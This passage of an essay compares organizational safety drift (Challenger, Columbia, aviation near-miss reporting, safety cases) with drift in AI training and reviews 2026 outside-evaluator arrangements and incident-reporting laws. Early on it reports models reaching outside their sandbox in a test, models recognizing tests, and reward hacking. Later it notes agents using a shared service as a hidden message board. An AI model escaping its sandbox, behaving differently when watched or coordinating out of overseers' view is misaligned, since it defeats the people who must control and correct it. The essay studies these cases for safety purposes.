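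The newer models may also have been better at recognizing the test. cheema notes that test awareness seemed to affect a choice in 35 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. That difference seems too small to explain the whole improvement, unless awareness also came to affect behavior more strongly. The comparison is rough because the audits were separate from Siren.

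Siren also tested something like production pressure. Some instructions included deadlines or warnings about the consequences of failure, but removing them changed how often models reached outside by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, reduced the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. In this test, apparent permission mattered much more than urgency. We can infer little from this about pressure during training, because a deadline in the instructions does not change what training rewarded.

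Stating the rules also had a large effect. When the instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its limits, models became 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside it. These rules are weaker than the fixed constraint on the robot because a model can disregard an instruction, but their effect shows that some of the behavior depended on what the model had been told.

The fall in misuse across Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 is not evidence against drift in a learning algorithm. The three are separate products, and Anthropic could change the training data, the scoring and the tests between them, so the fall may reflect people noticing a problem and correcting it. It does not show whether any one model's safety margin grew or shrank as its training continued.

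### Where the comparison holds

Inference from success works in almost the same way in learning algorithms as in organizations. Both can take a run of good results as support for a smaller safety margin when the run is too short to include the rare harm. Both also face pressure, although for a learning algorithm it comes from a score that developers wrote. Correction is weak in a learning algorithm only when training omits the harm, includes it too rarely, or penalizes it too little.

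"Normalization" and "complacency" are metaphors when people apply them to a learning algorithm. An algorithm that reduces a safety margin has not grown used to the danger, and a warning would change nothing unless it affected the score or the policy's inputs. The developers, however, can normalize deviance in Vaughan's sense if they see reward hacking in one training run after another and accept it because no released model has caused a disaster.

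A system that keeps learning could literally drift. A language model does most of its learning before release and then usually stays fixed until its developers train it again. A released model may therefore behave unsafely because it lost some of its safety margin in training, without losing any more in use.

Researchers could test for drift by training a learning algorithm in a simulation with a known safety boundary and a rare, heavily penalized failure, and measuring its margin from the boundary throughout training. They could then repeat the training with the same reward for speed but a frequent penalty for near misses. If the margin shrank gradually in the first set of runs, mostly in runs that had not yet failed, and held steady in the second set, the algorithm would have drifted for the reason Rasmussen's model suggests. If the margin shrank just as much in both sets, that would suggest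 some other cause.

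## Ways of keeping a safety margin

An organization can protect its safety margin by setting limits in advance, asking for fresh evidence before each operation, making the safety boundary easier to see, and giving people outside the operation the power to stop it. Researchers have tested few of these remedies in experiments, so most of the evidence comes from organizations that tried them. The pressures that cause drift also gradually weaken the remedies.

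### Limits written in advance

People who set a limit before an operation don't yet have a result to defend. If the limit is later crossed without harm, they have a reason to move it, so they also need to decide beforehand how they will respond if it is crossed.

NASA had limits of this kind in its launch commit criteria, the conditions that had to hold before a shuttle could lift off. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit the Rogers Commission had asked for, found that NASA waived an average of two criteria per launch. The auditors recommended that NASA allow no waivers for most of the criteria and keep a short separate list of those that could be waived and who could waive them. They also wanted NASA to name the person responsible for each final decision, because its many boards and panels encouraged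 individuals to defer to the group.

Strict rules can reduce safety if they cover too much. After Challenger, NASA greatly lengthened its list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and it formally treated them all alike. The National Research Council thought this could make flying less safe, because senior managers would have less attention for the most likely failures.

People can also avoid a rule by reclassifying the problem it covers. The auditors wanted launch officials to justify in writing how they had dealt with every anomaly before the next flight. Such a rule could easily have missed the foam loss of October 2002, because managers classified it as less serious than an in-flight anomaly. A limit on the measured size of the damage would have been harder to avoid.

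### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, spreads safety warnings between companies. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares what it learns. The FAA, which pays for the system, generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

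The number of reports can't show whether flying has become more dangerous, because a rise may mean more problems or more trust in the reporting system. People also report only what seems unusual to them, so the system can miss the kind of drift that Dekker described at Alaska Airlines.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that between 1990 and 2007 American airlines improved their safety after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. Their result agrees with the experiments on how people interpret near misses, but it may share the rocket study's statistical weakness if they relied on running totals of past events.

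*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, 2016) found that people recognized near misses more readily when they thought the project was important. A manager can therefore help by saying what is at stake, though staff may stop listening if every minor report describes a catastrophe.

METR (2026) treated two of its own security incidents as near misses. In March attackers stole a key and used it to run AI models at METR's expense, and in May METR saw attackers probe its systems and fail to reach internal data. METR published an account of both incidents and spent more on security. These incidents were easier to report than most near misses, because the attackers were outsiders and METR did not have to blame a colleague.

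### Fresh evidence before each operation

Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers produce new evidence of safety for each more capable model, because past success can give false assurance. Developers could cite earlier releases as precedent, but not as proof that the new model is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

British regulators and armed forces have long asked for something similar, a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for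 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

NASA engineers had to write a justification for keeping any part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The National Research Council found that these documents seemed biased toward showing that the design was safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. Requiring evidence therefore does little good if the people who write the argument already know what it must conclude. Someone else needs the time and money to look for evidence against that conclusion.

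A *premortem* is an easier way to challenge a group's confidence. Before making a decision, members imagine that the project has failed and write down why. Barkett and colleagues suggest that AI developers do this before a release and trace the chain of decisions that could have led to the imagined failure.

Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 students to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not show that premortems prevent failures. Boisjoly in effect wrote a premortem six months before Challenger's last flight, when he warned that the crew could die if a field joint failed, but no rule required his managers to answer the warning.

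### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to show people where the safety boundary is and let them practice working near it. He had doubts about adding margin instead, partly because of research in which changes in behavior offset the benefit of separate bicycle paths. But such changes may cancel only part of a margin's benefit, so his examples are a good reason to check how people respond to a new margin, but not a reason to reject adding one.

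In a nuclear or chemical plant, the risk analysis used to get the design approved can help show where the boundary of safe operation lies. Rasmussen wanted its assumptions to become specifications that operators monitor. Suppose the analysis assumes that a backup pump fails in 1 percent of tests. If the pump fails four times in 100 tests, the assumption is probably wrong, because a pump with a 1 percent failure rate would have less than a 2 percent chance of failing at least four times. The operators would learn that a layer of protection was weak without waiting for an accident.

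Krasnovsky has proposed a way to measure drift in software operations. One version tracks *retries*, the extra attempts that software makes when a request fails. A retry can rescue a request, but too many can overload the system. If r is the share of attempts that are retries and ρ is the limit that engineers have set, the margin m and its change are:

m = ρ − r

Δm = Δρ − Δr

The second equation separates a change in the limit (Δρ) from a change in how the system is running (Δr). Suppose retries rise from 15 to 30 percent of attempts, while engineers raise the limit from 20 to 50 percent. The calculated margin grows from 5 to 20 percentage points, so someone who watched only the margin would think safety had improved, even though the system is doing more repeated work.

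Krasnovsky tried the method on eight recorded runs of a demonstration system with scripted faults. A monitor that tracked changes to the software gave 304 readings, all correct. One that ignored those changes gave 129, of which 80 were correct. The method also recorded the direction of change. In two runs, retries made up 16.7 percent of attempts at some point, but the share was rising in one and falling in the other.

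These tests evaluate the method's measurements, not its effect on safety. Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing the chosen limits leads to failures, or that engineers who act on the readings have fewer failures. The method is still unproven, and it leaves out the organizational pressures behind the drift.

### People who can stop the work

Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report outside the chain of managers responsible for a release, that those managers be unable to overrule a decision to stop it, and that any safety objection get a written answer.

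The National Research Council saw a danger in giving safety staff too much of the responsibility for managing risk. Only program managers control a program's design and money, so the council thought they must remain responsible for its risk, while safety staff assess that risk and check that the agreed work gets done. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent authority over NASA's technical requirements and all waivers of them. The two views are compatible if managers stay responsible for the risk but someone else decides on waivers.

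Separate reporting lines are neither necessary nor sufficient for good checking. The software testers whom Feynman admired worked for IBM, the contractor that wrote the shuttle's software. The National Research Council questioned their independence for that reason and wanted someone outside the shuttle program to approve the results. Feynman's observation suggests that the testers' habit of treating every late error as serious mattered at least as much as their place in the organization. But this habit is easier to lose when the people in charge could save money by dropping it.

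NASA's record after its two shuttle accidents is mixed. The central safety office it created after Challenger never controlled the safety staff at its centers, and later budget cuts undid some other reforms. After Columbia, NASA redesigned parts of the fuel tank, had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit, and prepared rescue flights. Before that accident, it had treated safe returns as proof that lost foam was harmless. When a large piece of foam came off during the next launch, in July 2005, NASA stopped flying for almost a year, even though the shuttle returned safely.

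NASA also set up the independent technical authority, but reorganized it in 2006 so that it worked through the center directors. Before the next launch that year, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the heat shield was damaged. The officials' objection did reach the person making the decision, unlike Thiokol's in 1986.

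The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss and retired in 2011. By the earlier formula for safe flights, 22 successes rule out only a risk above about 13 percent per flight. The record is too short to show that the reforms worked, and the program ended before anyone could see whether they would last.

An independent accident investigator can question assumptions that everyone in an organization shares. The NTSB does not regulate airlines, so it has no approval of its own to defend when it criticizes the FAA. Barkett and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would publish its findings in full. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, and it usually starts work after an accident. Regular inspections come sooner, and the drug-factory study found that they stopped quality routines from decaying.

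### Outside assessors at AI companies

Several AI companies let outside assessors work inside them in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, and that they miss risks that depend on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors all its agents.

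Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

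In November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on eleven weeks at the company and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to redact. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's complaint that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

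A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on 4 December that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not show the committee the full text and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The concern about other developers is serious, because publishing ways to build AI faster could add to the danger under study. But the committee could read the material in confidence, and White did not explain why that would be unsafe.

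Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a research center with some AI company staff and acknowledges close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal authority. METR can still find and publish problems, which is a weaker check than bank supervision but more than outsiders had before.

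METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which each company had to approve disclosures about itself and could leave without public notice. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its judgment calls. A company with something embarrassing to hide would have the most reason to leave, so reports produced on these terms will tend to make the industry look safer than it is.

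OpenAI began its own program in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

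OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily. Another weakness of short visits is that, if AI companies behave like drug factories, their practices will improve around each assessment and slip again afterwards.

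Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system with four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support treaties between governments. Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature, as she explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Auditors need precise claims and accepted ways to check them, and the study of how AI might escape human control has few of either. Her objection applies less to simple claims, such as that a company monitors every training run. Auditors could start with those while researchers work on the harder ones.

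### Legal duties to report incidents

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table covers duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | In force | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
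| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours |

These laws are a weaker defence against drift than aviation's reporting system, because most of their reporting requirements apply only after actual harm. California's law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents began using a shared service as a message board in May 2026, they had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. California and the EU probably would not have required a report at that stage, when a warning would have been most useful.

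A legal duty to report problems can also discourage people from looking for them if anything they find could lead to penalties. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report. AI regulators could add a similar confidential channel for near misses and keep mandatory reporting for serious harm.

### A record for one anomaly

An organization can combine several of these remedies in a short record that it opens whenever it observes something the designers did not predict. The example below uses the O-ring erosion on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. The expected and observed values and the suspected cause are historical, and the other entries are invented.

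| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Expected value | No erosion |
| Observed value | 0.053 inch on a primary ring in the right booster |
| Mechanism known? | No; Thiokol suspects holes in the putty |
| Limit | No erosion, until a ground test reproduces the damage and shows what prevents it |
| Who may waive it | One named official at NASA headquarters, in writing; nobody on the booster project |
| Expiry date of any waiver | The end of the next flight, or 1 June 1982 if that comes sooner |

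With this record in place, headquarters could not have approved the third flight without hearing about the erosion, as happened in reality.

A third flight without erosion would not have been a good reason to close the record. If erosion affected one flight in nine and Thiokol's changes to the putty made no difference, the next flight would still have had an 89 percent chance of showing no erosion, and there would have been a 70 percent chance that none of the next three showed any. The limit therefore depends on a ground test instead of more flights.

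The waiver record would gradually become less effective as a safeguard if renewal became routine. Marshall's launch constraint on the nozzle joint weakened in this way because Mulloy, the booster project manager, could waive it himself. To prevent this, NASA would have had to refuse any renewal that relied on the same evidence as the last one, and to hold the launch if the waiver had expired.
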